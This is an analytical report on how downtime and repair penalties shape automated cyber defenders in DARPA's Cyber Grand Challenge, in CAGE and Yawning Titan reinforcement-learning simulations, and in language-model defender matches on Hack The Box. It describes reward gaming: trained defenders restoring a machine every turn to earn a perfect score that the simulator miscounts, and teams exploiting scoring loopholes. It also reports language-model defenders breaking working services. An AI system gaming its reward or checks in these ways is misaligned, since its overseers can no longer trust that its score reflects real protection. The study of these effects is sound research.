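Price and colleagues wanted research that industry could readily adopt, so they tried to reproduce the pressures that real security products face. In the final, they lowered the overhead allowance to 5% to match what they took to be industry requirements, citing the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a contest for new security defences. They set the penalty for downtime at a full round because they believed real operators find downtime very costly and rarely tolerate it.

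The round of downtime also gave rivals time to inspect each new program, a step that DARPA added after public comment on the rules. And it discouraged machines from constantly swapping programs to disrupt their rivals' attacks without repairing anything. Team Shellphish agrees that some deterrent was critical, because even a simple patch can easily break an exploit.

The penalty for patching was much too high to model real operations, though. One round was about 6% of a typical service's time in the contest. If a company restarts a server for five minutes to install a patch and then runs it for a month, the restart takes up about 0.01% of that time. The contest also made breaches less damaging than usual. Programs kept no files, and every new connection started a fresh copy, so an intruder had to break in again each round and couldn't remain inside, as intruders in company networks often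 do.

The designers also penalised time and memory use to encourage machines to fix particular flaws. They didn't think applying general protections liberally would advance the field. Such protections usually add checks throughout a program, while a targeted fix may change only a few instructions, so the penalties were supposed to favour targeted fixes without banning general protections.

Teams found a way around the availability penalties. Because the smallest services were so sensitive to overhead, the organisers had padded every program with an embedded PDF and a calculation over its contents, neither of which the service needed. During testing before the final, teams could discover that removing the padding freed memory and time, which they could then use for general protections without losing much availability. Many replacements used significantly fewer resources than the reference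 programs. Price and colleagues concluded that, on small programs, availability penalties alone can't force teams to make targeted fixes.

The qualifier's rules left another loophole, because an attack counted only if it crashed the program with a memory fault or an illegal instruction. A patch that checked for an invalid memory access and made the program exit just before the crash would have counted as blocking the attack and earned defence points, even though the same input still shut the program down. The availability tests would have detected the problem only if one of their ordinary requests had also triggered the exit.

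Exiting was a reasonable defence on DARPA's platform because it ended only the attacker's own connection. If one program handles every customer, an attacker could keep the whole service offline by repeatedly sending the input that makes it exit. That service would still get a perfect availability score in a test that sends only ordinary requests while no attack is under way.

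## Would the Cyber Grand Challenge machines have scored more by patching less?

Most of the machines would have scored more by patching less. Mechanical Phish, which finished third, patched nearly every service in the final, and its builders later calculated that it would have come second if it had never patched. Of the seven machines, only Mayhem and Xandra gained points by defending their services. Mayhem, the winner, patched just 10 programs, while Xandra, the runner-up, seems to have patched far more widely.

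### How the finalists patched

Mayhem's builders treated each patch as a bet on whether rivals would attack. Alex Rebert, who led the team, tells Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that a machine shouldn't patch a program that nobody is going to exploit, because it would lose points for nothing. Ideally the machine would predict the next round, but Mayhem had to rely on signs. If it found a flaw within seconds, it patched, because rivals would probably find the flaw too. The organisers also notified each machine when its programs crashed, which suggested that somebody had found a flaw, though not that they could exploit it. Mayhem also tended to avoid patches that exceeded the 5% overhead limit Brumley describes.

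Rebert's team expected some rivals to patch whenever a program crashed, so Mayhem sent inputs that crashed a program even when it couldn't exploit the crash. The team hoped that rivals would take the service down unnecessarily. Another team attacked availability more directly. According to Price and colleagues, some of its attacks went into an endless loop after scoring, which used up the victim's processor time and could slow the victim's other services. The organisers didn't measure whether this changed anyone's score.

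Mayhem stopped working properly about halfway through the final. It had captured 185 flags by round 49 and captured only two more afterwards. DARPA's published scores show that this mattered little. Mayhem earned 125,028 points from round 50 to the end, while a machine that did nothing would have earned about 125,300. Over the same rounds, Xandra earned 126,566 and Mechanical Phish, which attacked and patched throughout, earned only 122,908.

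Team Shellphish, a group of hackers from the University of California, Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish. They considered never patching, patching when exploited, patching after launching an attack of their own, and always patching. They thought patching when exploited would be best, but couldn't find a reliable way to detect exploitation. They also expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, because machines had crashed roughly that share in the qualifier, so always patching made sense. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recall in *Mechanical Phish* that the team made the choice a few hours before the start, and say that it "cost us the victory".

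Mechanical Phish submitted its best patch in a service's second round, or a round later if it had an exploit ready, so that it could attack first. Its patches were all general protections that required no knowledge of the flaw. If the organisers' feedback showed that a patched program performed too badly, the machine restored the original and never patched that service again.

Several teams avoided patching the same service twice. Price and colleagues describe one unnamed team that generally waited for a sign of compromise and then patched once. It kept that patch even when feedback showed zero availability for the service, because at the last minute the team had removed the code for handling such cases. Another team replaced about half of its programs whether or not anyone had attacked them, and usually uploaded a new version when feedback was poor.

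All but two teams also avoided network filters, which could have blocked attacks before they reached a program. The designers had expected teams to use them to move defensive work out of their programs, but the teams couldn't estimate in advance how much delay the filters would cause.

They had more success at hiding the overhead of general protections. Mechanical Phish stripped out the padding that DARPA had added to every program and optimised the code, since DARPA had compiled many programs without the usual optimisations. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues believe that DARPA included the padding partly to reward tools that could remove it. The designers describe this effect as unintended.

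### Replaying the final with fewer patches

Team Shellphish recalculated its score under other strategies. The table also includes a second estimate for an idle machine, from an independent analysis of DARPA's data, and a simulation by Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, in *How Shall We Play a Game?*

| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish as it played | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch, but still attack | 267,065 | 2nd |
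| Patch only after launching its own attack | 271,506 | 1st |
| Follow the game model | 268,543 | 2nd |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 or 258,500 | 3rd |

Mechanical Phish won $750,000, the same prize an idle machine would have won. First place was worth $2 million and second place $1 million.

For the never-patch score, the team assumed that once any machine exploited a service anywhere, Mechanical Phish would suffer the same attack in that round and every later one. This assumption is harsh because real attacks sometimes stopped, and harsher still if it includes attacks that Mechanical Phish itself launched, as the description implies. The independent estimate for an idle machine counts a service as exploited only in rounds when an attack succeeded against somebody, which explains most of the difference between 255,678 and 258,500.

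Other assumptions in the recalculations favour patching less. Rivals may have held back exploits because every opponent had already patched, though Team Shellphish thinks this was rare because Mayhem had patched so few programs. The recalculations also leave rivals' scores unchanged, although a less protected Mechanical Phish would have given its attackers more points. Patching after attacking beats Mayhem's real score by only 1,464 points, so 44 extra hits by Mayhem, at about 33 points each, could have reversed the order. The case for second place is stronger than the case for first, because the never-patch score is about 5,000 points above Xandra's.

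The noise in DARPA's measurements was of a similar size. In a service's first round, before anyone could have patched it, the machines' average availability scores ranged from 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish to 0.9985 for Jima, the University of Idaho's machine. If that gap lasted all day, it lost Mechanical Phish about 4,000 points. That is more than its lead over the fourth-placed machine, but much less than the 12,613 points by which its score with no patching exceeds its real score.

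Patching after attacking worked well because Mechanical Phish was good at attack. It exploited 15 services, more than any other machine, and all the machines together exploited only 20 of the 82. Its own success was therefore a good sign that a rival might succeed too, and the rule would have avoided most of the pointless patches.

These scores rely on hindsight. Bao and colleagues tested whether a machine could have chosen better using what it learned during the contest. Their model is a game between two players. Each may or may not know about a flaw, and neither can directly see what the other knows. A player who knows about the flaw can attack, patch or save it for later. Attacking is risky because the victim may copy the exploit and use it, and patching is risky because the opponent can study the patch to find the flaw. The model requires estimates of how likely each player is to discover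 the flaw or copy an attack, how quickly each can patch, how long each takes to turn a patch into an exploit, and how much an attack is worth. An algorithm then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own.

To apply this to the final, the researchers treated each program as a separate game between Mechanical Phish and a single opponent representing all six rivals, and replaced the model's payoffs with the contest's scoring. In one test, they estimated the opponent's abilities from the first 80 rounds and replayed the remaining rounds, which involved 11 programs. The model outscored the real machine on five programs and tied it on the other six, for a total of 40,733 points against 38,599. In the other test, they estimated the opponent's abilities from only the first 15 rounds, and the model scored 268,543 points over the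 whole contest.

The simulated machine assumed that a patch was free until it had tried it. After the first round of patching, it knew the patch's true effect on availability, and it withdrew patches that were too costly. The contest's rules make it possible to work out when withdrawal pays. Suppose $R$ rounds remain, the patch loses a fraction $s$ of the availability score, and the machine expects $X$ exploited rounds without it. Restoring the original takes the service down for another round, so keeping the patch earns $200(1-s)R$ and withdrawing it earns $200(R-1)-100X$. Withdrawal is better when

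$$sR > 1 + \frac{X}{2}.$$

With ten rounds left and no attacks expected, the machine should withdraw any patch that lowers its availability score by more than 10%. If it expects to be exploited in two rounds, the limit rises to 20%.

The model scored about 14,000 points more than the real Mechanical Phish, but less than 1,500 more than a strategy of never patching, and it scored lower than a strategy of patching after attacking. It assumed that an untried patch wouldn't lower the score, which probably didn't help, because the published rules included a round of downtime for patching. Bao and colleagues also held the rivals' behaviour fixed and leave open how sensitive the results are to errors in the estimates. The simulation is good evidence that always patching was a poor strategy for this machine, but weaker evidence that a machine needed game theory to do better.

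### Was the downtime penalty to blame?

The penalty alone was too small to make patching everything a losing strategy. DARPA's data cover 1,422 service-rounds, so an idle machine that nobody exploited would have earned $200 \times 1{,}422 = 284{,}400$ points. The independent estimate of 258,500 is 25,900 lower. At 100 points per exploited round, the difference implies 259 exploited service-rounds, or about 3.2 per service. A patch that caused no slowdown had to prevent only two exploited rounds to make up for its penalty.

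If a machine had patched all 82 services perfectly, its gain over doing nothing would have been

$$259 \times 100 - 82 \times 200 = 9{,}500 \text{ points}.$$

That would have brought an otherwise idle machine to 268,000 points and second place, based on the 1,340 service-rounds left after one round of downtime for each service. But losing about 3.5% of the availability score would have cancelled the whole gain. The calculation is approximate because no patch could run before a service's fourth round.

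The exploited rounds behind the average of 3.2 were all on 20 of the 82 services, at about 13 rounds each. Perfect patches for those 20 would have gained 21,900 points after downtime, while perfect patches for the other 62 would have lost 12,400. A machine that had some way to tell which services to patch would have reached 280,400 points without launching any attacks.

Davidson's slides, *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, divide each machine's results from defence this way. Davidson, who worked on Xandra, doesn't define the measure there, but the figures are consistent with a comparison to a machine that patched nothing.

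| Machine | Final score | Services someone exploited | Services nobody exploited | Net result of defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +8,849 | −477 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +15,071 | −13,441 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | +13,162 | −25,308 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | +473 | −10,901 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | +8,188 | −25,385 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | +244 | −10,903 | −10,659 |
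| Crspy | 236,248 | +3,280 | −27,971 | −24,690 |

Mechanical Phish's net loss of 12,146 points is close to the 12,613 that its builders calculated separately. Mayhem's gain may be somewhat overstated, because an unpatched outsider would have faced attacks from all seven machines, while Mayhem never faced its own.

On services that nobody exploited, Mechanical Phish lost about twice as many points as it would have with perfect patches. Before the final, its builders tested their patches on programs from the qualifier and found that fewer than 2% broke a program or pushed its performance below 85%, so they stopped checking function and performance before deployment. In the final, the machine produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of them (22%), ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow. A timing bug also made it submit different patches for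 the same service in different rounds, and each submission took the service down again. It made 107 submissions in all and lost about 17,000 points to the downtime that followed.

One incident accounted for much of Mechanical Phish's net loss from defending. After it patched a service in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. The machine responded by withdrawing all of its patches, which caused still more downtime. It scored 3,808 points over rounds 40 to 42, when an idle machine would have scored 8,700. The shortfall of nearly 4,900 is equivalent to about 40% of the net loss. Team Shellphish blames interference between DARPA's measurements of different services. Price and colleagues describe what looks like the same behaviour in an unnamed team and attribute it to the team's own software, because one service was using so much processor time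 that it slowed others on the same computer. Under either explanation, the machine withdrew good patches because something else had distorted their measured performance.

Davidson's figures also suggest that wide patching would have raised Mechanical Phish's score only if rivals had exploited more than 38% of the services, and they exploited 24%. Mechanical Phish lost an average of 408 points on each service that nobody exploited and gained 658 on each that somebody did. Its builders expected rivals to exploit 70%. At that rate, patches of the same quality would have gained about 27,000 points, so always patching was reasonable given the forecast. The forecast was too high because it came from the qualifier, where a simple crash counted as an attack.

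Few services were exploited, partly because the attackers were unreliable. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, in part because a stray line of code stopped it from working on services made of several programs. If it had exploited all of those programs, roughly half of the services would have been under attack, and patching widely might well have been worthwhile even with Mechanical Phish's mediocre patches.

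Attackers and patches have both improved since 2016. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and used language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. DARPA reports that the teams supplied 11 patches for flaws the organisers hadn't planted, and that the average cost per task was about $152. More exploits and better patches would both favour patching under the 2016 rules.

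### Xandra's wide patching

Xandra, built by a team from the University of Virginia and the software company GrammaTech, patched widely in the final and still did well. Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser (2018) report in *Xandra* that the machine ranked first in security, second in availability and fourth in attack. Mayhem ranked first in availability but sixth in both security and attack, although its long idle spell affected all three results.

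Xandra's scores suggest that it patched several services before anyone had attacked them, although Team Shellphish guessed that it had patched only when it detected an attack. Xandra lost 13,441 points on services that nobody ever exploited, equivalent to about 67 full rounds of downtime. In the contest's third round, the earliest in which a patch could take a service down, it scored only 1,700 points, while an idle machine would have scored 2,600.

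Xandra's patches were effective and added little overhead. They rearranged blocks of code so that attackers couldn't rely on knowing where things were, and added checks that stopped a program from jumping to places where it had no reason to go. Checking every jump would have been slow, so Xandra first tried to prove that some were safe and left those unchecked. Rivals exploited Xandra's services in 61 service-rounds, the fewest of any machine, and Davidson reports that they got past its defences in only one. The other 60 presumably came before a patch was running or on services without one.

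Even so, all this defence gained Xandra only 1,630 points over leaving everything unpatched. By the same calculation as for Mechanical Phish, its patching would have broken even if rivals had exploited 22% of the services, only slightly less than the share they did exploit. If Xandra had not patched the 62 services that nobody exploited, it would have scored about 275,500 and won.

### Why an owner shouldn't wait for an attack

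Price and colleagues conclude that the best strategy in the final was to patch a service only after detecting a successful attack on it. A machine that notices an attack at the end of a round stays exposed for one more round while it submits a patch, so waiting loses 200 points on each exploited service. An unnecessary patch also loses 200 points, so waiting is better whenever rivals exploit fewer than half of the services. With perfect patches in 2016, waiting would have lost about 4,000 points to early breaches on 20 services and saved 12,400 on the other 62.

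More generally, let $f$ be the share of services that someone will attack, $B$ the loss from breaches before the patch is running, and $D$ the loss from downtime. Waiting is better when

$$fB < (1-f)D.$$

With 20 of 82 services exploited, this means $B$ must be less than about three times $D$. In the contest the two were equal. For a company whose server holds customer records, a breach could easily be thousands of times worse than a few minutes of downtime, so waiting would be right only if attacks were extremely rare. The company also couldn't undo the theft of those records by patching late, whereas a late patch in the contest limited the damage to the points already lost.

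A defender that waits for an attack before patching also has to detect the attack, or it will never patch. Team Shellphish found that crashes were an unreliable sign of exploitation and that replaying the recorded network traffic was difficult. In the final, a bug limited Mechanical Phish's traffic analysis to the first 15 rounds.

One advantage of the best-scoring rule in Team Shellphish's recalculations is that Mechanical Phish would have patched a service after exploiting it on rivals' machines, even if no one had broken into its own copy. An owner could adapt this rule by having a defender attack a private test copy and patch whatever it manages to exploit. This would still miss flaws that only a better attacker could exploit. In the 2016 final, rivals exploited five services that Mechanical Phish never managed to exploit.

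## What do trained network defenders learn when repairs cost points?

Defenders trained in simulation mostly keep repairing machines when each repair loses them a point, and many repair too much. Repair penalties seem to affect which machines they repair and how much they rely on other protections. But the published experiments don't isolate the effect of a penalty so large that leaving machines unrepaired would score higher.

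Researchers train these defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to a higher total. This can take millions of attempts, so the training uses simulated networks, where mistakes harm nobody. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, people chose each machine's patching policy and sometimes misjudged the rules. A trained defender instead learns its policy from the reward, so if skipping repairs earns more reward, enough training should in principle produce a defender that skips them.

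### The CAGE challenges

Much of this research uses the CAGE challenges, public contests in which teams submit software to defend a simulated network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, CAGE 2, held in 2022. Its network supports a factory and has three sections: user computers, enterprise servers, and an operational section with the server that keeps the factory running. The intruder starts with full control of one user computer, from which the defender can't evict it, and tries to reach the operational server. Only certain machines connect one section to the next (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025, *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*), so the intruder has to take over several machines on the way.

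An episode lasts 30, 50 or 100 turns. Each turn, the defender takes one action for the whole network. Apart from watching or waiting, it can:

- analyse one machine for signs of an intruder;
- remove an intruder that has only ordinary user access, which is free but fails against full control;
- restore a machine to its original state, which expels any intruder but costs a point;
- place a decoy, a fake service that delays and exposes the intruder, which is free.

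The reward for each turn is

$$-0.1h - s - r - 10i,$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary computers under the intruder's full control (leaving out its starting point), $s$ is the number of servers under its full control, $r$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and $i$ is 1 if the intruder disrupts the operational server. The best possible score is therefore zero. An intruder with only user access costs nothing, so a defender that removes it before it gains full control loses no points at all.

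### The ten-turn trade

Restoring a user computer loses the defender as many points as leaving it breached for ten turns. If the intruder would stay on that computer and do nothing else, restoring it improves the score only when more than ten turns remain. A breached server loses the defender one point per turn, so restoring one improves the score whenever more than one turn remains.

The trade also matters earlier in an episode, because a restored machine still has the weakness that let the intruder in. An intruder that already knows the machine's services usually needs two successful actions to regain full control. If it comes straight back, the defender has given up one point to avoid losing about 0.2. Restoring a user computer is then worthwhile only if it also slows the intruder's progress towards the servers.

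Slowing the intruder can easily be worth losing a point. With five turns left, ignoring a breached user computer loses half a point less than restoring it. But restoring is the better choice if ignoring the computer adds more than a 5% chance that the operational server will be disrupted for one turn. Late in an episode, a defender that responded perfectly to these penalties would neglect only the user computers that gave the intruder little help in spreading.

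### What the best entrants did

Over 100 turns, the winning entry scored an average of about −14 against B-line, an attacker that knows the network and heads straight for the operational server. It averaged about −17 against Meander, which takes over each section before moving to the next. Each restoration subtracts a point and nothing adds points, so the winner can't have averaged more than about 14 restorations per episode against B-line or 17 against Meander.

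In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that the first- and third-placed entries both generally cleared intruders from a machine within one or two turns of a break-in.

Both also restored machines unnecessarily. In 65% to 70% of restorations, the intruder had only user access, so the free removal would have worked just as well. Removals made up about 56% of the winner's actions, but almost all targeted machines with no user-level intruder.

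Some of the extra restorations could be insurance against a failed removal. A fifth to a quarter of successful exploits gave the intruder full control immediately, and a removal would then have wasted a turn. On a server, the defender loses one point for the wasted turn and another for the restoration that follows. At a 25% chance of full control, trying removal first loses half a point on average, compared with one point for restoring straight away. Restoring first is better only if an intruder with full control would do more than two points of further damage during the delay.

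The points penalty did at least count against indiscriminate repair. The organisers supplied a simple defender that used only restorations, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that a basic trained defender clearly outscored it.

### Changing the reward

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, retrained the CAGE 2 winner with altered penalties, then scored it with the original ones. In one version, they raised the 1-point penalties to 10 and the 10-point penalty to 100 but left the 0.1-point penalty unchanged. The penalty for restoring a user computer then equaled the total penalty for leaving it breached for 100 turns, the length of the longest episode. The average score against B-line barely changed, but against Meander it fell from −17.0 to −42.2.

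That result might reflect neglect of user computers. But the score against Meander also fell, to −43.7, in another version that divided every penalty by ten, which leaves the trade-offs unchanged. Training is evidently sensitive to the size of the penalties as well as their ratios, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the higher penalty for restoring caused the earlier drop. The number of restorations isn't reported either.

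Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) did count them in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They trained defenders against B-line in a corrected version of CAGE 2, using either the standard penalties or one of three simpler rewards that made restoring free. One simpler reward gave a point for each clean turn (no breach beyond the intruder's permanent foothold), another subtracted a point for each turn in which the intruder disrupted the operational server, and the third did both. The table gives averages per 100-turn episode.

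| Reward | Restorations | Restorations of user computers | Takeovers of enterprise servers | Disruptions of the operational server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalties | 85.6 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 0.03 |
| +1 for a clean turn | 66.3 | 62.9 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| −1 for a disruption | 28.6 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 4.93 |
| Both | 75.2 | 62.9 | 2.7 | 2.56 |

The standard defenders, which lost points for each restoration, performed the most restorations. They rarely restored user computers, though, and Bates and colleagues think this is because restoring one loses as many points as leaving it compromised for ten turns. The intruder has to pass through user computers to reach the servers, so a defender that ignores them may have to restore the same servers repeatedly. The standard defenders restored enterprise servers 57 times per episode, while those rewarded only for clean turns did so three times.

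This fits the theory, but weak training probably explains much of the total. The standard defenders averaged about −99 per episode, and 86 of those points came from restorations. The 2022 winner scored about −14 against the same attacker under the same penalties, so it restored at most about a sixth as often. Bates and colleagues used default training settings. They also offer another explanation for the pattern, which is that sacrificing enterprise servers may keep the intruder busy and away from the operational server, which the standard defenders protected best.

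Their experiments in a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, come closer to isolating the effect of penalizing repairs. One reward function subtracted a point per turn for each breached machine. Another also subtracted 0.5 for each restoration and 0.25 for each decoy. The added penalties led defenders to replace some restorations with decoys. Averaged over three rules for who moves first, restorations fell from about 79 to 68 per 100 turns and decoys rose from 21 to 32. The average number of breached machines hardly changed, at 6.3 without the added penalties and 6.2 with them.

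In a version without decoys, defenders could only scan the network, which carried no penalty, or restore a machine, so the penalty for restoring was the only difference between the two rewards. The published average of eight breached machines in five-machine networks must be wrong. Across the other four network sizes, an average of 6.99 machines were breached without the penalty and 6.96 with it.

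However, a penalty of 0.5 is too small to test whether defenders neglect repairs. It equals the penalty for leaving a machine breached for half a turn, so a successful repair would usually make up for it immediately. In CAGE 2, the restoration penalty equals that for leaving a user computer breached for ten turns. Bates and colleagues don't report restoration counts for the version with the 0.5 penalty. Neither study varies the restoration penalty alone in CAGE 2, so its effect there remains unmeasured.

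Free repair sometimes led to constant repair. In the Yawning Titan simulator, when the intruder moved first in each turn, defenders rewarded for clean turns restored a machine every turn. They earned a perfect 100 points because the simulator checked the network only after the repair, even though the intruder briefly held a machine in about 90% of turns. On a real network, constant repair would have made the machine unusable. When the defender moved first, the same reward led to less than one restoration per 100 turns, because free decoys could stop the intruder before it got in.

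### Repair charges in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 is larger and more realistic. A team of defenders protects several networks for 500 turns, restoring a machine takes five turns, and the score falls when simulated users can't work. The simulator also subtracts a point per restoration, although the reward tables in the contestants' guide omit this penalty. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that the penalty made up 41% of the points lost by KEEP, one of two leading defenders, and 27% of those lost by the other, H-MARL. KEEP restored about 77 machines per episode and H-MARL about 37. The difference in restoration penalties accounts for 40 of the 51 points between their scores.

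Even so, neglecting the network would be a very poor strategy here. Rice and colleagues report that a defender that does nothing scores about −6,600, while KEEP scores about −190.

The charge matters more for the last few repairs. Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that ordered restorations using exact information about which machines the intruder held. With H-MARL, the rule reduced other losses by 21.7 points per episode but added 46 points in charges, so the score fell by about 24 points even though the network was in better shape. Some of the charges were for repairs that never happened, because the simulator discards an order sent to a busy defender but still subtracts the point. When the rule waited until the defender was free, it reduced other losses by 28.7 points and added 25.4 in charges, so the extra restorations raised the score only slightly. Against a more destructive attacker,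 the version that waited raised the score by more than 400 points.

A third defender, HC-MARL, may show what happens in CAGE 4 when repair carries no penalty. Its published figures include about 230 restorations per episode and a score of −146, which can't both describe the same runs if each restoration loses a point. Rice and colleagues suggest that the scores may have left out the penalty or come from runs with far fewer restorations. If the penalty was missing, HC-MARL restored three times as often as KEEP, but nobody has confirmed this.

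### Paying for every minute offline

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders on 37 virtual machines running real operating systems. An automated attacker had two hours to move through the network, and the defender could act every 30 seconds. The defender could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network, but had no command to undo either action.

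The scenario's designers rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each breached machine, the defender loses points every turn equal to the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. For each machine it shuts down, the defender loses the full availability rating every turn, or half that if it only cuts off external access.

These penalties recur every turn, so unlike in CAGE 2, the trade-off doesn't depend on how many turns remain. The defender loses 7 points per turn for an office computer that is breached, 5 for one that is shut down and 2.5 for one that is cut off. Ignoring the risk of spread, shutting the computer down in advance saves points only if the attacker would otherwise hold it for more than 71% of the remaining time, and cutting it off does so only above 36%. A file server loses the defender 4 points per turn whether it is breached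 or shut down, so shutting it down can save points only by protecting other machines.

Nyberg and colleagues tested two trained defenders, a simple rule that responded to every alert, and five people with experience in log analysis who did the same job. The table gives average losses against an attacker that took the fastest route to the payroll server while simulated employees used the network.

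| Defender | Loss from breaches | Loss from defence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Responds to every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Trained without false alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |

Doing nothing scored better than every automated defender. The trained defenders could have matched it by never acting, but they took far too many machines offline, largely because ordinary employees' activity set off false alerts. The defender trained with some false alerts lost about a third as many points to its own defensive actions as the one trained with none. Both had trained under the same cost function, so the difference came from how they interpreted the alerts. A defender that overestimates the chance of a breach will take too many protective actions, even when the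 penalty for them is high.

Against an attacker that explored more widely, a defender that did nothing lost 10,875 points, the defender trained with false alerts lost 8,597, and the human defenders lost 2,875.

The researchers estimate that the penalty for breaches would have to be roughly 30% larger for any automated defender to do better than inaction against the direct attacker. Their averages support this only for runs without simulated employees. With employees, the penalty would have to be about 3.4 times as large.

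A real owner might well weigh breaches that heavily. The defender loses points for each minute a breach lasts, so if an intruder takes over the payroll server ten minutes before the end and copies its records, the defender loses 140 points, the same as for shutting down one office computer for 14 minutes.

### What the simulations leave out

CAGE 2 deducts one point for restoring any machine, whether or not anyone is using it. Claypoole and colleagues argue that the penalty should depend on how many users the repair interrupts and what they are doing. Decoys carry no penalty in CAGE 2, although real ones take effort to run, so a defender can avoid the repair penalty with less effort than it could in practice. *CybORG++* (2024) lists several programming errors in the CAGE 2 simulator, including mislabelled decoys, that probably influenced the strategies defenders learned.

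A larger gap is that these defenders mostly clean up after break-ins and don't fix the weaknesses behind them. Yawning Titan has an action that makes a machine harder to attack. Its original reward, as Bates and colleagues summarise it, deducts half a point for this action and adds up to four points for the improvement. It also gives half a point for doing nothing, deducts a full point for restoring a machine and penalises breaches only once the intruder holds more than 30% of the machines. With three machines out of ten breached, waiting therefore scores 1.5 points more than restoring one, at least for that turn. This reward would be a good test of whether a defender can learn neglect from its score, but Bates and colleagues used simpler rewards and left out the hardening action.

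Attacks are also far more common in these simulations than on most real networks. CAGE 2 includes one attacker that does nothing, and both entries Claypoole and colleagues studied scored a perfect zero against it, so they never restored a machine without cause. In every other episode, the intruder is already inside when the defender starts, so these experiments don't test how a defender behaves when an attack may never come.

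## Do language-model defenders fix weaknesses without breaking the service?

In 23 live matches from 2025, language-model defenders patched at least one weakness in just over half of their deployments. Fewer than half of the defenders that patched also kept their services fully available. Most of these failures seem to reflect a lack of skill rather than a response to the scoring, because defenders that found a weakness nearly always tried to fix it.

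A language model can read a service's code and change it, which the defenders in CAGE 2 can't do. It also gets its goals from written instructions, so a scoring rule affects its choices only if the instructions describe the rule, the model can watch its score, or its developers trained it on something similar.

### The Hack The Box matches

*Cybersecurity AI* describes the matches, which took place on Hack The Box, a site for practising hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines. Each team ran two agents at once, one to attack the rival's machine and one to defend the team's own machine with full administrator access. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, so the matches give 46 results for the same defending model.

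A team earned 100 points for capturing an ordinary user's flag and 200 for capturing the administrator's. The site awarded up to 200 more for availability, in two instalments of up to 100. Each instalment was based on every check up to that point, so an early outage lowered both. The defender's instructions told it to patch, keep services running and back up files before changing them. They warned of automatic checks but didn't say how many points an outage or a lost flag was worth.

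| Result | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a weakness | 28 | 60.9% |
| Patched at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched, kept full availability and kept the rival out | 7 | 15.2% |

One of the best defences was on a machine called Opera. The defender noticed a network service that ran a script in debugging mode, which would have let anyone who connected run commands. It backed up the file, removed the debugging option and restarted the service, then fixed two flaws in the website's code. It kept all 200 availability points, and the rival's attacks failed. The rival's defender found one of the same flaws only after the first team's attacker had used it.

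Defenders often broke services by changing settings that weren't weak, such as those for remote login. This leaves the owner with a broken service even if the defender fixed the actual flaw correctly. These cases count as failures, so the 23.9% figure understates how often the patches themselves were harmless.

The study is small, and its 46 deployments were 23 pairs that each shared a machine. The researchers didn't randomise the order of the matches or the agents' settings, and they sometimes had to redirect an agent. They counted a single patch as success however many other weaknesses remained, because Hack The Box doesn't publish a list of them. The site closed this type of match in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the experiment there with a newer model.

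### Unable to patch, or unwilling?

The match results partly separate defenders that found no weakness from those that found one but didn't patch it. Of the 28 defenders that found a weakness, 25 patched at least one. Twenty-one defenders patched nothing, and 18 of them hadn't found a weakness. The study doesn't explain the other three, which may have run out of time.

The matches show little sign that defenders considered a patch and rejected it to protect their score. The defenders had explicit orders to patch and no figures for calculating whether a patch was worthwhile, so the matches can't show what a defender would do if it knew the penalties and could decide for itself whether to patch. To find out, researchers would have to give a defender a known weakness and a working fix, tell it the scoring rule, and vary only the penalty for downtime.

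### How doing nothing scored

Even if the defenders weren't responding to the score, the match results show that it would have encouraged leaving services unpatched. In five matches, neither defender found or patched anything, and all ten teams kept the full 200 points. In one of those matches, an attacker broke in but captured no flag, so the breach didn't affect the result.

Of the 21 defenders that patched nothing, 14 kept full availability, compared with 11 of the 25 that patched. That comparison mixes different machines, so the seven matches in which only one side patched are a fairer test, because both sides in each match had the same machine.

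| Machine | Availability points, patched side | Availability points, unpatched side | Flag points conceded, patched side | Flag points conceded, unpatched side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darron | 175 | 175 | 0 | 0 | Draw |
| Ashlee | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 | Draw |
| Jayne | 50 | 100 | 0 | 300 | Patched |
| Juggler (first match) | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | Draw |
| Workspace | 200 | 114 | 100 | 100 | Patched |
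| Juggler (second match) | 171 | 200 | 0 | 0 | Unpatched |
| Envy | 167 | 200 | 100 | 100 | Unpatched |
| Average | 152 | 170 | 29 | 86 | |

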